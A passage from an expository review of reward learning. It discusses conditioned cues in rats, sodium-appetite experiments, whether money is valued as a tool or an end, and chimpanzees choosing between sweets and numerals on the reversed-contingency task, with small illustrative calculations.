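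Rescorla showed that the animals responded to the tone, but he did not test whether they would work for it. This weakens his evidence, because a sound can trigger an old response without being wanted. Rigoli acknowledges that researchers have not yet combined devaluation with a lever test for a second-order cue. There is evidence, though, that rats will work for such a cue. In *Preconditioned cues have no value*, Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum trained 15 rats by pairing a sound, B, with sugar pellets 48 times, then playing another sound, A, before B 12 times without food. The rats pressed a lever for A about as much as for B.

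Sharpe and colleagues reversed the order of training for another 22 rats. They played A before B while B still meant nothing, and only later followed B with food. These rats went to the food port when they heard A, which showed that they understood the sequence, but they would not press a lever to hear it. Rats worked for a sound only if it had come before something that was already valuable.

Reviewers' comments published with *Preconditioned cues have no value* questioned whether working for a cue is a good test of its stored value, and asked why a value the rat can infer should not be enough. Burke's results suggest that an inferred value is sometimes enough, since the rats worked for Y only because of the food it brought to mind. Y had come directly before pellets, whereas A had never come directly before anything the rats valued. Sharpe and colleagues suggest that this is why A gave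 the rats no automatic access to the value of the food.

A cue can also gain value from something other than food. In the experiments Rigoli reviews, rats avoid a lever that produces a cue for shock and prefer an option that produces a cue for safety. The safety cue may attract them only because it predicts that no shock will come. After only watching others receive a cue and then a reward, children worked for the cue themselves. But the experimenters did not devalue the reward, so we can't tell whether the children wanted the cue or what came after it.

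### Stored value and the reward function

Rigoli proposes that a neutral cue becomes a reward in two steps. First, during training, the animal stores a value for the cue but no record of what that value was based on. Later, when the animal makes a decision, the stored value enters the reward function, and the animal treats the cue as it would treat food.

For the first step Rigoli uses the Rescorla–Wagner rule, an older relative of temporal-difference learning:

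V(t + 1) = V(t) + α(R(t) − V(t))

V(t) is the cue's value on the current trial, R(t) is the value of the food or shock that comes with it, and α is the learning rate. If sugar is worth 10 and α is 0.5, the light's value changes as follows.

| Stage | R | Value of the light afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Light, then sugar | 10 | 0 + 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 5 |
| Light, then sugar | 10 | 5 + 0.5 × (10 − 5) = 7.5 |
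| Light, then sugar | 10 | 7.5 + 0.5 × (10 − 7.5) = 8.75 |
| Sugar, then sickness, with no light | No update | 8.75 |
| Light alone | 0 | 8.75 + 0.5 × (0 − 8.75) ≈ 4.4 |
| Light alone | 0 | 4.4 + 0.5 × (0 − 4.4) = 2.2 |

The fourth row explains Parkinson's result. The rat changes the light's value only when it sees the light, and it was not looking at the light when the sugar made it sick. The rule also accounts for Sharpe's two orders of training if B's value replaces R when A comes before B. A then gains value if B is already worth 8.75 but not if B is still worth 0, and later meals after B do not change A's value.

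The table describes only the first step, since the light's value is still an entry in the value function. That value alone could explain why Parkinson's rats learned to press the lever. A light with a stored value of 8.75 would strengthen lever-pressing just as the click strengthened the monkey's cord-pulling, even if the light's own reward were 0. On this reading, the light was still only a predictor of sugar, not a reward, and the rats had not yet had occasion to correct the prediction.

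Rigoli considers a version of this objection, which is that stored values cannot enter the reward function because the reward function excludes them by definition. He replies that this is too strict. If the reward function can be learned, a cue must be able to become valued for itself, and a cue whose stored value no longer depends on the food is valued in that way. His argument assumes that the rat plans. A rat that thinks ahead to the light and then to the sugar should refuse to press, because the sugar is now bad. If the rat presses, its planning must stop at the light and assign the light a positive value.

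The reply succeeds as an objection to the definition but does not show that the rats were planning. Parkinson's experiment rules out the explanation that the rats thought ahead to the sugar and knew what it was now worth. It can't distinguish a rat that plans as far as the light from one that does not plan and repeats whatever leads to a cue with a high stored value. In both cases the light can motivate behaviour when the rat has no current desire for sugar, and this is an important part of being an end. Whether to call the light's value a reward is partly a choice about where to draw the line between the two functions.

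How the value gets stored is also somewhat uncertain. If dopamine carries the prediction error, an artificial burst of it after a cue should give that cue value. But *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports that rats would not work for a cue just because a dopamine burst had accompanied it. Yet Rigoli cites many experiments in which drugs that raise dopamine in the nucleus accumbens make rats work harder for food cues. Dopamine may therefore make rats work harder for a cue that already has value without being enough to create that value.

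Planning takes a lot of thought, and Rigoli argues that this is why evolution produced animals that value a light even when it leads to spoiled food, which seems like a mistake. A chess player can't examine every line of play to the end, and Rigoli supposes that hunting was no simpler for our ancestors. If something such as money leads to good outcomes in most situations, an animal or a person can do much less planning by seeking it directly. Engineers shorten planning in a similar way by giving a program subgoals, but a subgoal remains a means to an end, whereas Rigoli thinks the learned reward becomes an end in itself.

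### A hated lever that became attractive overnight

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational ‘‘Wanting’’*, showed that the state of the body can override what an animal has learned about a cue's value. (This is Mike Robinson, not the Robinson of the addiction review.) They used sodium because laboratory rats eat plenty of salt and almost never run short, as *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* explains. A shortage therefore puts them in a state they have had no chance to learn about.

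Twelve rats learned what to expect from three metal levers that slid out of the walls. When one appeared, with a sound, a tube delivered a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth, and the rats gaped in disgust. Another lever came before sugar water and the third before nothing. The rats did not have to press the levers to receive the solutions. They approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

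After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe shortage of sodium. The next day they presented the levers without liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it within seconds and grasped, sniffed and nibbled it, although they had always found such strong salt disgusting. They pushed the lever down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the other two levers did not increase, so the drugs had not simply made them more active or fonder of levers in general.

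Over 80% of the rats also responded to the lever with licking movements that indicate liking, before any salt arrived. When the researchers gave them the solution, the rats licked as if it were pleasant. Several days later, once their sodium was back to normal, the lever lost most of its attraction, though the rats had not tasted the strong solution again in the meantime.

A rat that relied only on stored value would have kept avoiding the lever until it had tasted salt in its new state. Robinson and Berridge propose that the lever brought to mind the taste of salt, and that older brain systems for bodily need then judged that taste afresh. In their formula, if we leave out later events, the lever's motivational pull is

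r + log κ

where r is the value learned in the past and κ (kappa) stands for the present state of the brain's motivational system. In the familiar state κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the pull equals r. If r is −2 and the sodium shortage raises log κ to 5, the pull becomes 3. The formula does not say why κ should rise for the salt lever and not for the sugar lever. For that, the rat must also remember which lever goes with salt.

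The same systems also respond to the taste itself. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, dopamine cells in rats' midbrains fell below their resting activity when animals with normal sodium levels tasted salt. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced a larger peak in activity than sugar did. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* models this interaction between sodium state and taste with a drive term like Keramati and Gutkin's. Such a term can make salt rewarding when the rat tastes it, but for the lever to become attractive before any tasting, the rat must also use its memory of the taste.

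In separate rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that marks recently active cells. In the nucleus accumbens, Fos increased most in rats that were short of sodium and also saw the salt lever, and less in rats that were only short of sodium. This is evidence that the cue engaged the brain's reward circuits, though the groups were small.

Burke's results with sounds suggest why the salt lever's appeal changed with the body's needs, while Parkinson's cue kept its value after the sugar became bad. A cue can bring a particular outcome to mind, and it can also have a general value of its own. The salt lever's stored value was negative, so its new appeal must have come from the memory of salt. The appeal of Parkinson's cue came at least partly from its stored value, which the sickness had not changed.

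Another difference is that Parkinson's rats had to learn an action that produced the cue, whereas the salt-starved rats approached a lever that had already appeared. Robinson and Berridge note that in earlier studies, rats newly short of sodium often failed to choose actions that had earned them salt until they had tasted it in that state. Seeing a cue seems to make a difference, since other sodium-starved rats did press more on a lever closely paired with salt. Approaching the lever shows wanting, but we don't know whether the rats would have learned a new action to make it appear.

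### When nothing follows the signal

In every lever test described here, the cue came without food, so each successful press gave the rat a chance to learn that the cue no longer predicted food. Rigoli reports that animals gradually stop working for a learned reward when they repeatedly receive it without the food or other reward that gave it value. Psychologists call this decline extinction. The last two rows of the table show the same fall, from 8.75 to 2.2 in two trials. Real animals can be much slower. Over three days of testing without food, the healthy rats in Burke and colleagues' second experiment came to prefer the food cue more strongly, perhaps because they were still learning which lever produced it. They gave no sign that seeing the cue satisfied them and ended the search, as a meal would have.

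In extinction, rats lose interest in the light once sugar stops following it. This seems to favour the view that the light was always a prediction, since a rat would have no reason to lose interest if its reward function valued the light permanently. But on Dayan's theory, a sweetener that provides no energy should also lose its appeal. If we count sweet taste as a reward even though digestion can cancel its value, we can't exclude the light merely because its value can fade too.

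The fading may also be incomplete. An animal that has stopped responding to a cue in one box may respond to it again in another. The response can also return in the same box after some time has passed, which some researchers explain by treating the passage of time as a change of surroundings. The animal seems to have learned that the cue is worthless in a particular place and time, but still remembers its old value. These findings come from responses that a cue triggers, such as salivation or fear. Rigoli thinks learned rewards may recover in the same way, so that a rat that had stopped working for the light would work for it again in a new box, but researchers have yet to test this.

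## Money as a tool and as an end

Animals can learn to collect and spend tokens. Wolfe (1936), in *Effectiveness of Token-Rewards for Chimpanzees*, taught chimpanzees to put poker chips into a vending machine that gave them grapes. The chimpanzees then worked to earn chips, and they preferred chips that bought grapes to chips that bought nothing. Cowles (1937), in *Food-Tokens as Incentives for Learning by Chimpanzees*, found that chimpanzees also learned new tasks when the only immediate reward for a correct choice was a token they could exchange for food later. But these tokens always led to food, so the chimpanzees may have wanted them only for that.

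The same doubt applies to people and money, which is a far stronger incentive than a poker chip. *Money as tool, money as drug* (Lea and Webley, 2006) cites a 1953 experiment in which Schwab asked patients to hang from a gymnasium bar for as long as they could. They managed about 45 seconds on their own, about 75 with strong urging or hypnosis, and about 110 when Schwab offered $5 to anyone who beat their previous record.

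### Two ways a banknote could motivate

Lea and Webley, who study economic behaviour, wanted a biological explanation for this power. By their estimate, money is only about 3,000 years old, too recent for people to have evolved an instinct for it. They considered a tool theory, in which people want money only because it buys things they already want, and a drug theory, in which money also acts directly on motivational systems that evolved for something else. Saccharin acts this way because it tastes sweet but provides no energy. Erotic text does too, because it arouses readers even though nobody is born responding to print. Lea and Webley call such things "functionless motivators". They think money is both a tool and a drug, and suggest that as a drug it imitates the satisfactions of trading and of playing with small objects.

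In the terms of the chocolate bar example, money under the tool theory has value in the value function but a reward of 0. The drug theory is harder to describe in these terms, because Lea and Webley classify theories by whether money serves a biological function, not whether people want it as an end. For example, they count conditioned reinforcement as a drug theory, although a conditioned reinforcer may be only a means.

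Their evidence is a collection of cases in which people treat money as more than a means of exchange. Children overestimate the size of coins compared with similar objects. After a decade of inflation, British people remembered coins as larger under their old names than under their new decimal ones, though the coins were identical. When Britain replaced the pound note with a coin in 1983, the press was hostile, and people spent the coins faster than they had spent the notes. Young British adults thought money an unsuitable present for their mothers, but found a token for buying books much more acceptable. If money were only a tool, cash should be the more acceptable present, since it buys everything a book token does and more.

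These findings show that money has emotional and social meaning, but most of them are weak evidence that people want it for itself. The rule about presents makes money less welcome as a gift, and a son who gives his mother a book token may want to show that he has thought about what she likes. People might also misjudge the size of a coin because it is valuable to them, whether they value it for itself or for what it can buy.

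Lea and Webley also cite brain scans in which the offer of an immediate payment activated regions associated with immediate reward, even though the payment was a voucher for an online bookshop and the books would take days to arrive. They take this as evidence against the tool theory, which implies that only the later goods should matter. But under the temporal-difference rule, a voucher valued only as a means to a book could still cause an immediate response.

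### What the commentators said

Many of the researchers whose replies were published with Lea and Webley's article accepted that money has some appeal beyond its uses but rejected the drug theory. Don Ross and David Spurrett objected that the distinction fits almost anything. Most human sex does not lead to children, and people in rich countries eat more than is good for them, so sex and food would be drugs too. They added that true misers, who hoard money for the sake of having it, are extremely rare. Lea and Webley agreed that the distinction applies to other things, including cars and clothes, but thought money needed explaining more than these did.

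Simon Kemp and Randolph Grace predicted that if money is partly a drug, people should overvalue frequent-flyer points, which look like money but buy very little. In one British study, people would pay about £23 for 100 air miles worth between £7 and £12. In New Zealand, the median offer for 1,000 points was NZ$50, although a cheap ticket bought with them would have cost about NZ$12.50. Members of such schemes offered more than non-members, whose median was NZ$20. These findings are the most direct support for the drug theory in the exchange, but Kemp and Grace acknowledged that nobody had tested the idea rigorously. People may have offered too much because they did not know what the points would buy.

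The psychiatrist George Ainslie thought that people could find money rewarding without having a special instinct for it. People can call up pleasant feelings at will, but the feelings fade with overuse, so people tie them to events that are rare and hard to bring about, such as a sporting victory. Money makes a good prize because it is hard to get and, unlike arbitrary targets, useful. Ainslie knew people who were tempted to drive further for cheaper petrol than the saving justified, because they enjoyed finding the best price. He also observed that a fully predictable income loses its emotional value even though it buys just as much. This fits the behaviour of dopamine cells and suggests that some of the pleasure of being paid comes from surprise.

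David Booth and Paul Bouissac each suggested a hoarding instinct instead. Many species hoard well beyond their needs, and laboratory rats even hoard blocks of wood. Lea and Webley replied that most people save less than they mean to. Several commentators suggested that people want money for status. Lea and Webley classed this as a tool theory, since the money is a means to being admired.

### When pay and prices rise together

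If money is only a tool, only its buying power should matter. Economists call it money illusion when people respond instead to the number on the banknote. *A Nickel Ain't Worth a Dime Anymore* gives the example of 100 yuan, which buys more in Tibet than in Beijing, though people tend to treat it the same in both places. The same paper warns that much of the behavioural evidence for money illusion also has rational explanations. A worker who welcomes a pay rise during inflation may not have noticed that prices are rising, or may expect them to fall.

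Weber, Rangel and colleagues (2009) tried to exclude such explanations in *The Medial Prefrontal Cortex Exhibits Money Illusion*. Their participants earned money for simple tasks while lying in a brain scanner, and could spend it on goods from a catalogue. Pay and catalogue prices were both 50% higher in one condition than in the other. In an invented example, €10 buys two books at €5 each, and €15 buys the same two books at €7.50. The participants had seen both catalogues, and the researchers had told them that their earnings would buy the same goods in either condition.

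A brain region that tracked only purchasing power should have responded equally to both. Parts of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a valuation area, responded more when the sums were larger. Participants with the largest differences in brain response also showed more money illusion when they judged economic transactions outside the scanner.

The experiment shows that at least one valuation area does not simply calculate what a sum will buy, even when the person knows the answer. This counts against the strictest tool theory, but it doesn't show that money had become an end. Larger sums have almost always bought participants more goods, so the brain may have stored a high value for large sums and not corrected it for one session with an unusual catalogue. Parkinson's rats similarly kept working for a light much as before after the sugar had lost its appeal. The participants were also doing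 a task for pay, and the same region can respond to how well an outcome fits a person's current goal. Most importantly, the money bought goods in both conditions. Testing whether people value money apart from what it buys would require a condition in which it bought nothing.

Lea and Webley treat money illusion as evidence that money's appeal is partly disconnected from its use. They cite the view that the illusion arises because people struggle to work with face value and purchasing power at the same time. On that view, people want the goods money buys but sometimes miscalculate how much it will buy.

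### Money, food and erotic pictures in the brain

Money engages some of the same brain regions as rewards that people don't have to learn to value. Sescousse, Caldú and colleagues (2013), in *Processing of Primary and Secondary Rewards*, combined 87 brain-imaging studies in which a total of 1,452 participants received money, food or erotic pictures. All three rewards engaged the ventral striatum, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the amygdala, the anterior insula (a fold of cortex involved in taste and bodily feeling) and part of the thalamus.

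Individual studies have found similar overlaps. In *Impaired Cross-Talk between Mesolimbic Food Reward Processing and Metabolic Signaling*, the ventral striatum of 24 people responded both when they expected food and when they expected money. *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* reports that the middle part of the orbitofrontal cortex responded to winning in a study of 1,140 people aged 19, and that other experiments have found reward responses there to flavours, smells and pleasant touch.

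The brain also responds somewhat differently to money and food. According to *Reward Processing and Circuit Dysregulation in Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, Sescousse's group found that money tended to engage the frontmost part of the orbitofrontal cortex, whereas food engaged the anterior insula. One proposed explanation is that the orbitofrontal cortex represents abstract rewards further forward than basic ones, though the same review says this needs more evidence. The way people receive the rewards could also matter, since participants taste juice in the scanner but usually see a sum of money on a screen and collect it later.

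*Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism* reports an experiment in which people took naloxone, which blocks the brain's opioid receptors. The drug weakened the response to erotic pictures in the ventral striatum, the amygdala and the medial prefrontal cortex, but had no significant effect on the response to winning money. Perhaps erotic pictures depend more on the brain's systems for liking than money does. The result is only suggestive, because an effect that is significant for one reward and not for the other does not prove that the two effects differ.

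Newer work has not settled how brain responses to money and food differ. *Brain activations associated with anticipation and delivery of monetary reward* (Jauhar, Fortea and colleagues, 2021) is a meta-analysis of studies in which a cue signalled a possible payment. It covers only money, which makes the studies more alike but rules out a comparison with food. Money does activate the brain's reward regions, but so would something valued only as a means to food, so this activation does not show that people value money as an end.

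### Money as a reward paired with everything

The behaviourist B. F. Skinner argued that money is a strong reward because it comes before many other rewards, including food, drink, warmth and company. A light that comes only before food should lose its appeal once an animal is full, but money should stay rewarding whichever of these a person lacks. Skinner called such a stimulus a generalised reinforcer. According to Rigoli, he also expected such a reinforcer to be more valuable than a stimulus paired with one reward, and gave praise and high marks at school as further examples.

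Part of this follows even if money is only a tool. Suppose food is worth 10 to a hungry animal and 0 to a full one, and water is worth 10 to a thirsty animal and 0 to one that has drunk enough.

| State of the animal | Token that buys food | Token that buys food or water |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 10 | 10 |
| Full but thirsty | 0 | 10 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | 10 | 10 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

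A token that an animal can exchange for either food or water keeps its value after a meal because the animal can still spend it on water. Similarly, someone who has just eaten may still want to be paid because money buys other things, so wanting it then is not evidence that money is an end in itself. Skinner made the stronger claim that a token's power to reward would become independent of every particular need.

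The evidence for that claim is weak. Lea and Webley note that nearly all animal experiments pair a token with a single reward, and that the token stops motivating the animal once it no longer wants that reward. Attempts to link one token to several rewards have mostly failed. Patients in psychiatric hospitals have worked hard for tokens exchangeable for various goods and privileges, but they already understood money, so their behaviour can't explain how money came to be rewarding. Rigoli also finds at best modest experimental support for Skinner. He proposes that the number of contexts matters more than the number of rewards, so money should be worth more to someone who has used it in many markets than to someone who has used it in one. Researchers have yet to test this systematically.

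An experiment with smokers suggests that a strong need can make money less attractive. Arthur Markman and colleagues approached German students who had just sat through a long lecture without smoking. They kept half of them inside with coffee, which increased the craving, and took the other half outside to smoke with their coffee. Each student could then buy raffle tickets at 25 pfennigs. For some the prize was three cartons of cigarettes, and for others it was about the same value in cash. Craving made students slightly more likely to buy tickets for the cigarettes. Those offered cash bought tickets fairly often after smoking but rarely while craving.

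Cash would have bought the same cigarettes, so a student who thought of money as a tool had no reason to treat the prizes so differently. The draw was a week away, so neither prize could have relieved the craving. Markman and colleagues conclude that people with a strong need stop treating money as a general tool. The finding is some evidence against a pure tool theory, but it is also a problem for Skinner, whose generalised reinforcer should not depend on whether a person needs a cigarette.

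### When money stops buying things

Experimenters can't easily devalue everything that money buys, but governments sometimes make money itself worthless. Paul Romanowich and colleagues reproduce a 1923 photograph from Germany of a woman using worthless banknotes as kindling. They argue that money stops being rewarding through extinction, as other conditioned reinforcers do. Lea and Webley agree that people lose interest in a failed currency very quickly, as the tool theory predicts. In countries with high inflation, people stopped wanting the local currency but still wanted dollars, which could still buy things.

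Some people do stay attached to money they can no longer spend. Lea and Webley mention anecdotes of people who cling to old or foreign money, but keeping a few coins in a drawer is weak evidence of a lasting reward, especially as people also keep ticket stubs. Giorgio Ascoli and Kevin McCabe cite experiments in which people kept trading money while it was losing value, and infer that they valued the money itself. But money that is losing value can still be useful to anyone who trades it away in time.

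On this evidence, money mostly fails the devaluation test. However, the comparison with Parkinson's rats is not quite fair, because the rats had not seen the light since the sugar was devalued, whereas German shoppers in 1923 found out every day how little a banknote would buy. Unlike rats, people can also learn from a newspaper that a currency is worthless. Under these conditions, a brief attachment to money for its own sake could disappear before anyone measured it.

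The remaining test is whether getting money ends the pursuit of it. Following Aristotle, the philosopher Adrian Walsh contrasts making money, which no sum completes, with building a boat, which is finished when the boat is ready to sail. Walsh's Aristotelian concludes that money cannot sensibly be a final goal. In Craig's terms, a wage may end a day's work without ending the search for money, so money looks more like a step towards something else than like a meal.

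But a person might also want money for itself and never have enough. Ascoli and McCabe suggest that appetites for scarce things evolved without a natural limit because our ancestors could rarely be sure of getting more. The test can't distinguish such an appetite from wanting more money to spend. Ross and Spurrett argue that problem gamblers crave the gambling itself and appear to value money only as a means to keep playing, even though their behavior looks like an unlimited desire for money.

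## Chimpanzees that choose well with numerals and badly with sweets

Wolfe's chimpanzees worked for poker chips because they could exchange them for grapes. Chimpanzees can also use a symbol for food without seeming to want the symbol itself, which sometimes gets them more food. The evidence comes from the reversed-contingency task, in which an animal points to one of two amounts of food and receives the other, so it has to point to the smaller amount to get the larger one.

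*Counting in Chimpanzees* (Boysen, 1993) describes how the task began as the first stage of a study of deception. A chimpanzee called Sheba pointed to one of two dishes of sweets. The experimenter gave the sweets in that dish to another chimpanzee, Sarah, and Sheba got the rest. Chimpanzees are not generous with food, so Boysen expected Sheba to eventually learn to point to the smaller amount. Sheba had eight sessions each with one sweet against two, one against four and one against six, and never did better than chance. When the chimpanzees swapped roles, Sarah did no better.

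Sheba already knew the numerals from 0 to 8, which she had learned by matching them to groups of sweets, and she could add them. When Boysen's team hid a card with a 3 in one part of the laboratory and a card with a 1 in another, Sheba could find both and then point to a 4. She did better than chance at such sums from the first session. The team now replaced the sweets with numerals. If Sheba pointed to the 1 and the other card was a 4, she received four sweets.

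| Day | Sheba chose between | Correct choices out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Numerals | 8 (67%) |
| 2 | Numerals | 9 (75%) |
| 3 | Numerals | 10 (83%) |
| 4 | Sweets | 2 (17%) |
| 5 | Numerals | 9 (75%) |
| 6 | Numerals | 8 (67%) |
| 7 | Sweets | 2 (17%) |
| 8 | Sweets | 2 (17%) |
| 9 | Numerals | 9 (75%) |

The first day's score could be luck, since guessing gives eight or more correct choices out of 12 about one time in five. But guessing would produce a total as high as Sheba's 27 out of 36 over the first three days only about once in 500 attempts. When the sweets returned, she pointed to the larger amount in 10 of 12 trials. Five days of success with numerals did not improve her choices with sweets on days 7 and 8.

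The smaller numeral was always 1 in these sessions, so Sheba might just have learned to point to the 1. Boysen tested this in eight more sessions, four with sweets and four with pairs drawn from all the numerals Sheba knew. The results were almost the same as before, so she was following a general rule of choosing the smaller number.

Boysen and Berntson (1995), in *Responses to quantity*, reported the same contrast in two chimpanzees choosing between amounts of one to six sweets. A rival waiting to be fed might have made it hard for the chimpanzees to think clearly. Boysen, Berntson and colleagues (1996), in *Quantity-based interference and symbolic representations in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, tested five chimpanzees without a partner and removed the sweets that the animal pointed to. All five still failed with sweets but improved immediately with numerals. According to Murray, Kralik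 and Wise (2005), in *Learning to inhibit prepotent responses*, they were still choosing the larger amount of sweets after 400 trials, and did worse than chance on another 200 mixed in with other conditions.

### How visible food could override a known rule

Boysen and Berntson propose that two processes compete. The sight of food makes a chimpanzee reach for it, and more food makes it reach more strongly. The chimpanzee also learns from the results of its choices that pointing to the smaller amount gets it the larger one. When sweets are in view, the urge to reach is stronger than the learned rule. The chimpanzee can read an amount from a numeral, but a numeral doesn't look or smell like food, so the urge is weak and the chimpanzee can follow the rule.

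Some invented numbers make this easier to follow. Suppose a chimpanzee values each choice by the number of sweets it brings, and that each visible sweet in a dish adds a pull of w towards that dish. If S is the smaller amount and L the larger, then

advantage of pointing to the larger amount = (S + wL) − (L + wS) = (w − 1)(L − S)

With one sweet against four and w = 2, pointing to the four scores 9 (1 for the sweet received plus 2 × 4 for the sweets pointed to) and pointing to the one scores 6 (4 + 2 × 1), so the chimpanzee makes the wrong choice. With numerals, w is 0, so pointing to the four scores 1, pointing to the one scores 4, and the chimpanzee makes the right choice. When w is more than 1, the wrong choice's lead in score grows with the difference between the amounts. This matches the 1996 experiment, in which the chimpanzees did worse when the two amounts were further apart.

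Boysen, Mukobi and Berntson (1999), in *Overcoming response bias using symbolic representations of number by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, found that the pull of visible sweets can't fully explain how chimpanzees choose. Given a choice between a numeral and real sweets, the chimpanzees did better than chance, and about as well as with two numerals. If the only difference were that sweets have a pull and numerals have none, they would have chosen the sweets every time and been right only when the sweets were the smaller amount. Boysen and colleagues had predicted the result. They thought that reading even one numeral would lead the chimpanzee to compare the options as numbers, which would also weaken the pull of the sweets.

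Research on brain damage also suggests that animals choose between foods and between symbols for foods in different ways, and that an animal may be able to use what it knows in one kind of choice but not the other. Murray and colleagues describe monkeys with damage to the network linking the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex. After eating their fill of one food, these monkeys chose another when both were in view. But when they had to choose between objects that stood for the foods, they followed their old preferences. Healthy monkeys took account of what they had just eaten in both cases.

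### Learning the rule without symbols

Chimpanzees can solve the task without numerals, and so can monkeys. Murray and colleagues offered six rhesus macaques a choice between one and four half-peanuts, which the experimenter held out on her palms. The monkeys chose the smaller amount in only 11% of trials in the first session. All six reached 90% after an average of 1,087 trials, though the fastest needed about 340 and the slowest more than 2,700. They also did well with a different experimenter, so they probably weren't relying on accidental cues from the first.

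On average, the macaques spent about 500 trials choosing correctly only half the time. Murray and colleagues suggest that the monkeys got stuck because peanuts were both the choice and the reward. A monkey that picks one peanut and gets four has reason to value one peanut more as a choice, but its value for four also rises because it has just enjoyed eating them. If it picks four and gets one, both values fall. In either case, the two amounts stay about equally attractive.

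Numerals might also help because a chimpanzee that points to a 4 and gets one sweet can learn to avoid the 4 without changing how it values four sweets. But this would only make learning faster, and the chimpanzees in the 1996 experiment improved immediately. Murray and colleagues instead think the chimpanzees had learned the rule with the sweets but could not act on it while they could see food.

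Other apes have learned to choose the smaller amount of food to get the larger one, even with the food in full view. Vlamings, Uher and Call (2006), in *How the Great Apes Perform on the Reversed Contingency Task*, tested 18 chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans with raisins or pieces of grape. Each ape had 30 sessions, with some trials using open dishes and others using dishes whose coloured lids stood for particular amounts. In the last ten sessions, six of the apes did better than chance in every condition. Performance differed little between species overall but considerably between individuals. When the choice was between one and four pieces in open dishes, a chimpanzee called Sandra was right every time, while another, Jahaga, was right in only 25% of trials. The choice between four pieces and an empty dish was harder, and Jahaga pointed to the empty dish in only 2.5% of trials.

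Monkeys and lemurs have often needed extra help. In experiments that Murray and colleagues review, Japanese macaques learned to choose one piece of food over four only when choosing the four brought them nothing. Squirrel monkeys and lemurs learned the original task after similar training. But Murray and colleagues point out that experimenters usually abandoned the original task after about 200 trials. By then, their own macaques were improving but still chose the larger amount more than half the time. Many of the reported failures may only show that the animals needed more time.

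Apes that succeed may be learning to give less weight to the sight of food. *How the great apes* (2008) reports that when one amount was much smaller than the other, inexperienced apes scored far below chance and experienced apes far above it. With more similar amounts, both groups scored closer to 50%. The invented formula produces this pattern if experience lowers w from above 1 to below 1, since the largest differences then favour the right choice most strongly. An ape that had merely memorised which dish to choose for each pair would not be expected to show this pattern.

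Symbols therefore seem to let chimpanzees use the rule much sooner than they otherwise could. This conclusion needs some caution, because Boysen's chimpanzees had an unusual education. Before the task with Sarah, Sheba had earned food for picking the larger of two numerals in one series of lessons and the smaller in another. She already had practice at choosing the smaller numeral, though she still had to work out which of the two rules applied. That practice may explain some of her early success, but it can't explain why she and the others did so badly with sweets.

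### Children who point to less to get more

Young children have the same difficulty as chimpanzees. Carlson, Davis and Leach (2005), in *Less Is More*, asked children aged three and four to point to two sweets in order to get five. Among 101 children, success was related to age, verbal ability and scores on other tests of executive function, the ability to control one's own attention and behaviour.

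In a second study of 128 children, the researchers replaced the sweets with stand-ins that were increasingly remote from them. For example, a pebble for each sweet would be less remote than an arbitrary picture. Three-year-olds did better as the stand-ins became more remote. If the problem is the pull of the food, as Boysen and Berntson proposed, performance should improve by degrees as the options remind the child less of food. This result therefore supports their explanation better than a simple comparison of sweets with numerals does.

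The children's results also make it less likely that the chimpanzees succeeded with numerals only because of their years of laboratory training. A more remote stand-in may help because it reminds the child less of eating, or because it makes the child stop and work out what it means before pointing. The 1999 experiment with one numeral and real sweets suggests that working out the meaning matters, at least for chimpanzees.

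### Deacon's claim about symbolic thought

The anthropologist Terrence Deacon used these experiments to support a much broader claim about what symbols do for people. In his book *The Symbolic Species*, he argued that moving to more abstract kinds of representation "progressively frees responses from stimulus-driven immediacy" (quoted in Bennett, 2015, *The semiotic life cycle and The Symbolic Species*), which leaves room to think of alternatives. Deacon (1996) wrote in *Why a Brain Capable of Language Evolved Only Once* that the distance symbols provide gives humans "a form of agency, unavailable to other species". On this view, people can act against an impulse because they can represent the situation to themselves in words.

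In *Symbols Aren't Simple*, Deacon followed the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in distinguishing three ways one thing can stand for another. An icon resembles what it stands for, as a portrait does. An index is connected to it in space, time or cause, as a thermometer reading is to temperature. A symbol depends on a convention, and in Deacon's account words get their meaning mainly from their relations to other words. An index weakens if it stops appearing with its object, much as the rats' light lost its value when food no longer followed. A word can keep its meaning without appearing regularly with its object, as "skunk" does for people who almost never meet one.

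By this definition, the numerals may not have been symbols. A chimpanzee could learn that a 4 goes with four gumdrops as a rat learns that a light goes with sugar, which would make the numeral an index. But Sheba also knew something about how the numerals were related. She could add them and, after learning which was larger in neighbouring pairs such as 2 and 3, she chose correctly between 2 and 4. Deacon therefore has a reasonable case for calling them symbols, at least for Sheba.

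But icons and indices seem to help too. Vlamings and colleagues' apes learned only through training to connect coloured lids with amounts of food, and after the first ten sessions they did better with the lids than with open dishes. The researchers also cite an experiment in which children found it easier to wait for sweets when they saw pictures of them instead of the sweets. A picture of a sweet is an icon, the simplest kind of sign in Deacon's scheme. With both aids, as with numerals, the animal or child can't see the food.

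Some researchers would count the lids as symbols. Lyn and Christopher (2020) describe another common criterion, that a symbol brings to mind a full representation of what it stands for. Even when lids covered the dishes, the apes found the choice between none and four harder than the choice between one and four, and Vlamings and colleagues infer that the apes were thinking of the amounts. On this looser definition, symbols may well explain the improvement, but using them is no longer the special human ability Deacon had in mind.

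The evidence from three-year-olds also poses a problem for Deacon's account, which, according to Bennett, has human children mastering the task with little difficulty. Three-year-olds can talk, but they still struggle when the sweets are in front of them, so language is evidently not enough to keep visible food from swaying their choice. Some macaques learned the task without any symbols, though they took far longer, so language isn't necessary either.

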